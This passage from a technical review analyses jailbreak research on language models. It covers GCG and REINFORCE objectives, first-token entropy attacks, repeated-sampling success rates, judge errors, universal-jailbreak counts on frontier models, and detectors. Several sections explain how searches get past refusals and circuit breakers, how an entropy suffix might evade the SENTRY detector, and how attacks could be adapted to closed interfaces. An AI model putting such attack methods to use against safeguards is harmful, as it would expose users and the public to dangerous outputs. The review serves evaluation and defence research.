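Under GCG, Gemma 3 looks safer than Llama 3.1 when judged on one answer, but less safe when judged on fifty. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's rare but severely harmful answers. The reversal is weak evidence by itself because it appears under only one of the five attacks, and with 100 requests neither gap (7 and 8 points) is statistically significant.

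REINFORCE-GCG gives better evidence that testing one answer per request can hide a difference between models. Gemma and Llama each gave a harmful single answer to 37% of requests. With fifty answers per request, Gemma gave at least one harmful answer to 84% of requests and Llama to 68%, a gap with a p-value of about 0.008. Llama must therefore give harmful answers to fewer requests than Gemma, but more often on each of those requests.

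The same pattern holds for the two defended models under GCG. With one answer per request, Circuit Breakers answered 3% of requests harmfully and the deeply aligned Llama 2 answered 6%, rates too close to tell apart with a hundred requests. With fifty answers per request, the rates were 12% and 37%.

### Fewer refusals, but not more harmful answers

A success rate reduces each answer to a yes or no. Beyer and colleagues instead looked at the full range of the judge's harm scores and found that the answers fall roughly into three clusters. Refusals score below 0.1. Answers between about 0.3 and 0.5 comply but are incomplete or irrelevant, and answers above 0.5 are harmful. The clusters stayed in place throughout the GCG runs, and the main change was that fewer answers were refusals.

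Beyer and colleagues found that during GCG runs against Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were not refusals rose, while the share of those answers that were harmful hardly changed. This was true for every cutoff they tried between 0.3 and 0.7. They first suspected the affirmative objective, which rewards a compliant opening regardless of what follows. But REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harm directly, gave very similar curves, even when the search used the same judge as the final scoring. They have no explanation for this.

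The average could still hide some improvement. As an attack overcomes more refusals, it probably starts to get answers to harder requests, and including them in the average could offset an increase in how harmful the answers to each request are. Tracking each request separately would show whether this happened.

Some attacks barely improve their prompts, but their reported success rates still rise if they sample a new answer at every step, because they get more tries. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt from each step with the first prompt, sampling fifty answers to each. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved their prompts consistently. AutoDAN improved its prompts only on the Circuit Breakers model, and BEAST only on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompts already worked well on the two ordinary models, which left little room for improvement.

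### Are the extra successes judge errors?

With more samples, a judge has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of fifty harmless ones. So a high ASR@50 might partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

In the human check described earlier, the judge was right on 59% of the greedy answers it had flagged and on 54% of the flagged answers from runs in which it had flagged only one of many samples. Its precision was poor in both cases, but sampling did not make it much worse, even though the second group should contain the most false successes.

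Beyer and colleagues then corrected the success rates. For single answers, they say they multiplied the rate by the judge's precision. For fifty answers, they estimated the chance that at least one flagged answer was truly harmful. If the judge flags m answers to a request and each is truly harmful with probability v, that chance is

1 − (1 − v)ᵐ.

With v = 0.54, one flagged answer counts as 0.54 of a success and five together count as 0.98. The corrected GCG rates are as follows.

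| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@1, corrected | ASR@50 | ASR@50, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The corrected single-answer rates don't match the stated precision of 0.59, which would give 0.15 and 0.19. The published rates imply a precision of nearly 80%. The gain from sampling looks larger with the lower figures.

The correction for fifty answers is probably too small, because it assumes that the judge's errors on one request are independent. A model may keep giving the same irrelevant answer, and the judge may keep marking it harmful. In the worst case, the judge is either right about all the answers it flags for a request or wrong about all of them. A precision of 54% would then reduce the ASR@50 figures to 0.39 and 0.35, still about two to three times the single-answer rates of 0.15 and 0.19. Judge errors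 therefore inflate the numbers but probably don't explain the whole gain.

The change in ranking between Gemma and Llama is less certain. Beyer and colleagues report a single precision figure for all models and attacks combined, and the 8-point gap could come from a modest difference in how accurately the judge scores the two models.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Even 1,000 samples can miss behaviour that matters when a model has many users. If none of n independent answers is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is about 3/n. After 50 harmless answers, the true probability could still be about 6%, and after 1,000 it could still be about 0.3%. At 0.3%, a model that received the same request a million times would give about 3,000 harmful answers.

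Developers therefore have to extrapolate from a limited number of samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to predict rare events, including harmful behaviour, before a model's wide release, but it doesn't look for the best combination of sampling and prompt optimisation. The 2026 method by Feng and colleagues applies the same kind of extrapolation to attacks, predicting ASR@1000 from 100 samples per request.

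Requests that produce no harmful answers during the test are difficult to forecast. A request with a success probability of 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing none in 100 samples, so it usually looks the same as a request that can never succeed. But over 1,000 samples, it has a 63% chance of at least one success. Feng and colleagues' forecast accounts for such requests by assuming that success probabilities across requests follow a smooth curve. The forecast could be far off if some requests have a small chance of success that the curve doesn't capture.

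### Do varied attacks transfer, and do they make better training data?

More samples from one prompt can't show whether other prompts would also work. The search has to find different attacks to test that, and there is a stronger case for using diversity objectives for this purpose.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues in 2024, on models that are now old, show how misleading a success rate on one target model can be. Their success-only attacker succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma 2B with almost identical prompts. When the same prompts were tried on ten other models, they succeeded 91% of the time on Mistral 7B and never on the other nine. The GFlowNet attacker with its second training stage succeeded less often on Gemma 2B (85%), but succeeded 23–77% of the time on the other ten. Even an untrained model given a few example attacks succeeded 8–27% of the time on those ten, doing better than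 the success-only attacker on all but Mistral 7B.

A varied collection of attacks is also reusable. Lee and colleagues tested their stored attacks on a new model, kept the ones that worked, and repeated only the short second stage of training. This gave a clearly higher success rate than using the old attacker unchanged.

They also tested whether varied attacks make better training data for defence. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six attack methods and had Gemma 2B write a refusal to each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each set and tested every copy against the prompts from all six methods. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet prompts was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods. None of the other copies could defend against the two-stage GFlowNet prompts.

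This result confounds the variety of the prompts with their effectiveness. For instance, the attacker with a novelty reward never succeeded against Gemma 2B, so the copy trained on its prompts learned to refuse 1,024 requests that had not worked as attacks. The copy might have done badly for that reason alone.

The 2026 experiment by Kwon and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison. They trained the target model to refuse one method's attacks and then tried another's. The table adds results for other methods, averaged over three trials.

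| Source of attacks | No extra training | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only (PPO) | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 64.1% | 19.9% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 83.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 0.8% |

The success-only attacker, the GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet had initial success rates within about two percentage points of one another, but after the target model had learned from GFlowNet attacks, their rates were 0.03%, 4.7% and 22.5%, respectively.

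The most informative comparison is between training on GFlowNet attacks and training on Stable-GFlowNet attacks. Both attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time, so their success rates can't explain much of the difference in protection. The most likely reason is the variety of the attacks. The fluency rule contributed more to that variety than any other single change. The comparison with Jailbreak-R1 is harder to interpret because more than 90% of its attacks failed.

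Lee and colleagues also reused prompts written for the original model, and Kwon and colleagues seem to have kept their attackers fixed too, since the success-only attacker's success rate fell from 92% to almost nothing. A new attacker trained against the defended model might find different weaknesses. Training on a varied set of attacks protects against other known attacks, but a developer can't tell from these experiments how many unknown ones remain.

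### Counting jailbreaks on frontier models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. For the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the flagship models of June and July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They counted universal jailbreaks, which are attack templates that work on at least 75% of the requests in one area of harm. The five areas were chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

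The search used 1,500 templates assembled from 67 building blocks, most of which were adapted from public sources. A random procedure chose 1,000 of the templates, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Each template first had to work on at least half of a sample of 8 requests in an area, and then on at least half of another 24. Templates that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the area. The search had no entropy or diversity objective, so its variety came from how it combined the blocks.

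| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random templates | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert templates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A single success rate across all five areas would hide that one weakness was repaired while others remained. The expert templates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, the number for Grok 4.5 was similar to that for Grok 4.3 or higher.

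However, many of the 385 templates overlap because the red-teamer reused the building blocks that tended to work, so they do not represent 385 separate weaknesses. On Grok and Gemini, the areas weakest against random templates were also weakest against expert ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert templates exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than uncovering new kinds.

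They correct for overlap only when estimating what an attacker would have to spend. For two templates u and v, the overlap ρᵤᵥ is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any blocks common to all templates. If wᵥ is the estimated chance that template v passes both the screening and the final test, the effective number of jailbreaks is

(Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ,

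where the lower sum runs over all pairs, including each template paired with itself. Ten equally good templates with no overlap count as 10, and ten identical ones count as 1. If every pair shares half its blocks, the ten count as 1.8, and no number of further templates with the same overlap could raise the total above 2. This measure therefore levels off much as average embedding distance does.

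In every area except biology, the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak was $102–206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful templates are similar, but the adjustment doesn't fit the attacker they describe, who tries templates in random order and stops at the first success. That attacker would take just as long to find one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix. The effective number would be more useful to the developer than the dollar figure.

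Judge errors affect this count and ASR@50 differently. On 600 answers labelled by people, the automatic judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. False successes hardly matter here because a template needs 54 successes out of 72 to count, but missed successes matter more. In biology, the judge missed a third of successes. If it missed them evenly, even a perfect attack would average a measured success rate of only 67%, below the 75% needed. The errors can't be entirely even, since Grok 4.3 did have universal jailbreaks in biology. Random search found none in biology on any of the four models in the table, but this result is less reliable than the cyber results, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

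The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also apply only to fixed templates. Timm and colleagues left out searches that adapt to the target model's responses, including GCG and most of the trained attackers discussed earlier. They expect adaptive searches to work better against the most robust models but to require far more resources.

The screening also removes templates that work only occasionally. A template that works on one request in ten has about a 0.5% chance of passing the first round in a given area, and almost no chance of reaching 75% in the last round. A model could therefore have no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard and still give harmful answers to a tenth of the requests.

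## How far can a search go without target answers or a judge?

A search that maximises first-token entropy chooses a prompt without example answers or harm scores, but "data-free" and "label-free" describe only that stage. Beyer and colleagues still had to supply harmful requests, because the search only adds a suffix to a request and doesn't identify dangerous subjects. They also had to choose the allowed first tokens, and they needed the target model's output probabilities. After the search, a judge had to check the 5,000 sampled answers, 50 for each of 100 requests, because high entropy doesn't show whether any of them are harmful.

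The judge also influenced the design. Beyer and colleagues preferred the first-token version partly because including later tokens didn't improve success, as measured by a judge. An attacker without a judge wouldn't know that, or whether to stop after 5 steps or 250.

### Four ways to refuse

Suppose a target model has four refusal openings and a suffix gives each a probability of 0.25. The entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, compared with 0.95 nats in the earlier toy case, where one refusal opening had a probability of 0.6 and two other openings had 0.2 each. The entropy objective therefore ranks this suffix higher, although the four refusals never lead to a harmful answer.

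To see when this can happen, let r be the total probability of all refusal openings. The entropy then splits into three parts:

H = [−r log r − (1−r) log(1−r)] + r × H_refusal + (1−r) × H_other.

The part in brackets is the uncertainty about whether the model refuses. H_refusal is the entropy over openings when it refuses, and H_other is the entropy over openings when it doesn't. With four equally likely refusals, all 1.39 nats come from H_refusal. In the toy case, 0.67 nats come from the part in brackets and 0.28 from the non-refusal openings.

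High entropy is therefore a sign of fewer refusals only if refusals begin with very few different openings. If there is one refusal opening and a hundred others, an entropy of 0.95 requires the others to have at least 12% of the probability. With two refusal openings, the minimum is 3%, and with three or more it is zero.

Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, came close to meeting this condition. Its two standard refusals, "I cannot" and "I apologize", share a first word, so the first-token objective treats them as one outcome. A compliant answer can also start with "I", so the first token doesn't always distinguish refusal from compliance. A developer could presumably weaken the objective by training a model to refuse in many different ways.

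The search can still get past the four refusals, because entropy rises from 1.39 to 1.61 if a compliant opening joins them and all five become equally likely. But much of the search may be wasted before that happens. If three other refusals and one compliant opening all start at 1% probability, the gradient pushes each of them equally hard, so three-quarters of the push goes to refusals.

Removing refusal words from the allowed set would make things worse. The objective rescales the probabilities inside that set, so r would drop out of the formula and leave only H_other. The search could then score highly while the model still refused 98% of the time. Counting all refusal openings as a single outcome would work better, but the attacker would need a list of refusals, which is a kind of label. With such a list, minimising r directly would be simpler.

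A low refusal rate r is not enough for the search to succeed. As in the toy case, the chance p that one sample is harmful is (1−r)h, where h is the probability that an answer with a non-refusal opening turns out harmful. For an even chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 samples, p has to be about 1.4%. If the model still refuses 60% of the time, h must be about 3.4%. Harmful continuations must therefore also be likely enough once the model has avoided a refusal, and first-token entropy carries no information about how likely they are.

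### The weak result against circuit breakers

The entropy objective did worst on Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, reaching 7% at fifty samples after 250 steps. A low h would explain this. Circuit Breakers acts once harmful content begins to form, so an answer may open without a refusal and still become incoherent. If all requests were equally hard and 40% of answers avoided a refusal, a 7% success rate would imply an h of about 0.4%. Beyer and colleagues don't report r and h separately for this model, so this explanation is an inference. The suffixes may also have failed to flatten the first-token distribution, or may have flattened it across several refusals. Counting the non-refusals among the fifty samples, and then the harmful answers among those, would largely settle which explanation is right.

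The affirmative objective reached only 11% on the same model, so the weakness is not specific to entropy. Both objectives try to change the opening, in different ways, and both did badly, as we would expect if the obstacle came after the opening.

The entropy objective still reached 55% against the "deeply aligned" Llama 2, whose training also aimed to lower h. This is not a counterexample, because the model still continued 2.8% of five-token harmful beginnings into harmful answers. If h were 2.8% and r were 0.6, fifty samples would succeed 43% of the time. To withstand repeated sampling, a defence has to push h well below 1%.

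### Does entropy track attack success?

If successful attacks generally raised entropy, the objective would have some support beyond its own results. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, tried to use such a rise to detect attacks. Their system, SENTRY, has the target model write ten tokens by greedy decoding and computes

score = Σ wᵢ × (−log pᵢ),

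where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token written. The weight wᵢ is larger for tokens whose removal would change the sentence's meaning more, and the weights sum to 1.

Rubenbauer and colleagues call this predictive entropy, but it measures only how surprising the chosen tokens are. A chosen token with probability 0.6 contributes the same amount whether the other 0.4 is split evenly between two alternatives or among four hundred, although the entropy is 0.95 nats in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

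The comparison used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 disguised harmful requests. The table gives the average score over the middle half of each group, and the share of disguised requests that succeeded.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Disguised | Success when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
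| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

On the Llama models and Mistral, the score rose sharply when the attack worked. Vicuna, which has little safety training, complied without any rise. On Falcon3, the score more than quadrupled from plain to disguised requests, but every attack failed. A rise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

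The success figures are rough because they come from a keyword search for refusal phrases. The disguises are also a confound. Some insert random words or ask for a persona, and strange prompts may produce less predictable text whatever their subject. The comparison didn't include harmless prompts with the same disguises, which would have tested this.

As a detector, SENTRY flags any prompt that scores above the 75th percentile of harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, it caught every successful attack, and 72% of the prompts it flagged were successful attacks. On Vicuna, it caught a third of successful attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues assume that attackers won't adapt to the detector, but a first-token entropy attack might evade it without adapting. If the suffix lowers the probability of the refusal's first token to 0.6, that token's surprise is 0.51, which adds only 0.05 to the score when ten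 tokens are weighted equally. The score of a plain harmful request on Llama 3 8B would rise from about 0.12 to 0.17, still below the threshold of 0.21, provided that the rest of the greedy refusal stayed as predictable.

*Furina* measured actual entropy, averaged over every token of eight sampled answers. Four existing attacks all raised it.

| Attack | Entropy per token (nats) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
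| None | 0.289 | 8% |
| AmpleGCG (generated suffixes) | 0.306 | 24% |
| PAIR | 0.316 | 18% |
| AutoDAN | 0.360 | 39% |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 0.378 | 81% |

The order by entropy doesn't perfectly match the order by success rate, since PAIR has higher entropy than AmpleGCG but a lower success rate. The size of the increase in entropy also predicts little about the change in success rate. AutoDAN and ActorBreaker differ by only 0.018 nats, yet one succeeds about twice as often as the other.

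Entropy levels indicate attack success even less reliably when compared across models. In a separate test, *Furina* reworded harmful requests in stages. Llama 3.2 3B had an entropy of 0.539 on the original requests, and attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Qwen3 8B had a lower entropy, 0.334, on the most heavily reworded requests, and attacks succeeded 77% of the time.

Variety of meaning followed yet another pattern. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average embedding distance between answers to the same request fell from 0.359 to 0.153 as success rose from 2% to 90%. Answers from a model that nearly always complies may be as similar to each other as answers from a model that nearly always refuses.

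### Averages and trends inside the model

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy while the model was processing the prompt. They applied the model's final output step to its internal state at eight layers, which gives a rough next-token distribution after each word of the prompt. For each layer, they compared summaries such as the average entropy with measures of how entropy changed from the first word to the last.

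Two prompts can have the same average entropy but different trends. Entropies of 5, 4, 3 and 2 average 3.5, as do 2, 5, 3 and 4, but only the first sequence falls at every step. Kendall's τ, one of the trend measures used, compares every pair of positions and equals the share of pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. τ is −1 for the first sequence and 0.33 for the second.

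They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On one pair of datasets, average entropy scored 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.89 on Qwen3 8B and 0.62 on Gemma 7B. Kendall's τ, which measures the trend in entropy over the prompt, was more consistent, scoring between 0.79 and 0.83 on all three. However, the direction of the trend varied by model, as entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen and to rise on Gemma.

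These results don't show that entropy tracks attack success. Nikolenko and colleagues did not let the models answer, and their harmful prompts were mostly plain requests from benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench. At least two of the models, Llama and Gemma, were base versions without safety training, so the trend in those models can't reflect weakening refusal. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, the best trend measure dropped to between 0.35 and 0.44, worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that it reflects the structure of a prompt rather than the content of the request. They have not yet compared it with simple baselines such as prompt length.

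The trend was generally clearest in the middle layers. At the final layer of Gemma, Kendall's τ averaged 0.46. An entropy search uses only the final output at the last position of the prompt, so these findings give it little support.

### Correlation and cause

The correlation in *Furina* could arise because successful attacks raise entropy, rather than the reverse. The paper measures entropy over the whole answer, and a compliant answer can usually vary more than a stock refusal. Suppose refusals average 0.28 nats per token and compliant answers 0.40. An attack that moves half the answers from refusal to compliance then raises the average to 0.34, even if the entropy of each kind of answer stays the same.

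One result suggests that entropy doesn't rise only because the model switches from refusing to complying. On Llama 2 7B, moderate rewording raised entropy from 0.345 to 0.387 while the success rate stayed at 1%, so nearly half of the total rise came before the success rate increased. Comparing the entropy of refusals with and without an attack would be a better test, because all the answers compared would be refusals.

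An entropy search tests the cause more directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues report a success rate of 46% from fifty samples without a suffix and 84% with suffixes optimised to raise entropy. But a suffix changes more than the entropy of one token, because it stays in the prompt throughout the answer and may disrupt the model's behaviour in other ways. Comparing these suffixes with others of the same length, made of random tokens or optimised to lower entropy, would show how much of the gain comes from entropy.

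### What a judge adds

An objective with a judge can reward whatever raises the chance of a harmful answer, including a higher h. The REINFORCE method of Geisler and colleagues samples answers y₁ to y_K to the current prompt, scores each for harm, and estimates the direction of improvement as

Σ [R(yᵢ) − average R of the other answers] × ∇ log P(yᵢ | prompt).

This is a weighted average over the samples, and the weights can be negative. Three answers with harm scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the search makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. If every answer scores zero, all the weights are zero too, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that pushes the search away from all of them.

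The affirmative objective is the special case in which the only "sample" is the fixed phrase and its score is always 1. In practice, each REINFORCE step uses up to four answers: a seed (normally the affirmative phrase), a random sample, the greedy answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. The method therefore uses both a target answer and a judge.

Testing the parts separately shows where the judge helps. On Llama 3 8B, GCG with the affirmative phrase alone succeeded 35% of the time, and adding a random sample barely changed this. Also keeping harmful answers found during the search raised success to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. An entropy search may also produce a harmful answer by chance, but without a judge it has no way to identify that answer and make it more likely.

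Using the judge only to choose among candidates also helps. Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with random token swaps and used the judge-based REINFORCE loss to select the best swap. This method beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin.

REINFORCE also did better against Circuit Breakers. With one greedy answer per request, it succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 2% for the affirmative objective. Harmful continuations were therefore rare under ordinary suffixes but still possible, and a search that took them into account found prompts that made them more likely. Success reached 50% when the seeds were harmful answers from earlier attacks on the undefended model, but that figure covers only requests where those attacks had worked. If these were the 73% that REINFORCE broke on that model, and all other requests count as failures, the overall rate is about 37%. Some of the answers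 also broke down into stuttering towards the end.

*Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no target phrase. The search alters a representation of the model's current answer until a judge classifies it as unsafe. It then adjusts the prompt to move the model's output towards the altered answer, and repeats both steps. After 100 rounds on Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded on 85% of AdvBench requests according to one judge and 86% according to another, compared with 51% and 41% for GCG. GCG runs for 500 rounds by default, so comparing the attacks after 100 favours whichever is faster.

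### What bias the judge brings

A search that maximises a judge's score looks for any answer the judge scores as harmful, including harmless answers it scores wrongly. Suppose that among many candidate prompts, ten draw harmful answers and twenty draw harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful. A search that can't tell these thirty apart ends on one of the judge's mistakes two times in three. Such mistakes also inflate the final count of harmful answers in an entropy search, but they can't affect which prompts it finds.

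In the GCG version of REINFORCE, the same HarmBench judge supplied both the reward and the final grade. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's flaws affect the objective, but they saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. Their version based on projected gradient descent provides a partial check on this problem, because it used a smaller judge during the search and the usual one for grading. The gains were mostly smaller but still present, such as an increase from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B. But both judges come from HarmBench, so they may make the same mistakes.

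The main judge in Huang and colleagues' search is given only the answer, not the request, so it can reward unsafe text that has nothing to do with the question. Altering an answer until a classifier changes its verdict is also a standard way to fool classifiers. To check for these problems, they had three other models grade the results on Llama 3 8B. The attack's success rate was 92% with GPT-4o as judge, 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 81%, 45% and 30% for GCG. The new attack beat GCG under every judge, so it wasn't merely exploiting the one used in the search, but its lead ranged from 11 to 33 points. ECLIPSE, which has a language model propose suffixes, scored 93% with GPT-4o and tied at 61% with Gemini, so the claim that the new attack beats every other attack under every judge is too strong.

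Beyer and colleagues suggest that future attacks could alternate between optimising and sampling, and use the intermediate samples to guide the search. If harm scores provided that guidance, the search would again depend on a judge and be affected by its errors.

### Larger models and closed interfaces

The evidence for the first-token objective comes from four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2025. Beyer and colleagues list larger models and other model families as future work. FAR.AI's security leaderboard tested flagship models from mid-2026, but with fixed templates, so its results can't show how an entropy search would perform.

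Beyer and colleagues argue that the objective suits closed models because it needs the probabilities of only one token. That is plausible where a provider reveals them, as Rubenbauer and colleagues note OpenAI's interface can. But the experiments used GCG, which also needs gradients. Without gradients, the attacker would have to propose token swaps at random or use gradients from an open model.

Some interfaces may return only the most likely tokens. If these hold 95% of the probability, the missing 5% could add between 0.15 nats of entropy (if it all belongs to one token) and about 0.7 nats (if it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000). The attacker could maximise entropy over only the listed tokens, as Hoscilowicz and Janicki did with the top 50 for images, but would then miss compliant openings too unlikely to be listed.

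When an interface returns only text, the attacker has to estimate entropy from samples. GCG compares 512 candidates per step, so taking a hundred samples for each would require 51,200 queries per step and 12.8 million over 250 steps. A hundred samples would still be too few to reliably tell a 98% refusal rate from a 97% one, because the standard error at 98% is 1.4 percentage points.

An attacker could instead optimise a suffix on an open model and reuse it on a closed one. When Huang and colleagues tested transfer with their judge-guided attack, prompts optimised on Llama 3 8B succeeded on the 70-billion-parameter version 35% of the time on AdvBench, down from 85% on the 8B model. The two models belong to the same family, so transfer to an unrelated model might well be weaker. Beyer and colleagues report no transfer test for entropy suffixes.

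### When the first token isn't the start of the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and many providers hide it. The first token the model generates is therefore the start of its reasoning. Flattening that token's distribution makes the start of the reasoning more varied, but the model may not decide whether to refuse until hundreds of tokens later.

SENTRY's results for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, a small reasoning model, seem to show the problem. The keyword test counted 94% of plain harmful requests and all disguised ones as successes. But the model had written only ten tokens per reply. These were probably the start of its reasoning, so they contained no refusal phrase even if the model would later have refused. The scores for the disguised requests were also nearly identical, with the lower quartile, average and upper quartile all at 0.81, so the model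 may have opened almost every reply in the same way.

Moving the objective to the first token of the final answer creates another difficulty, because that token depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose half of the possible chains of thought end in a decision to refuse and half in a decision to comply, and each decision fixes the first word of the answer. The first word's distribution across all chains has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but after any single chain its entropy is zero. An attacker who calculates entropy after one chain would wrongly conclude that the model always makes the same decision. To estimate the entropy across chains, the attacker has to sample many of them for every candidate suffix, which removes most of the computational savings that made a single token attractive.
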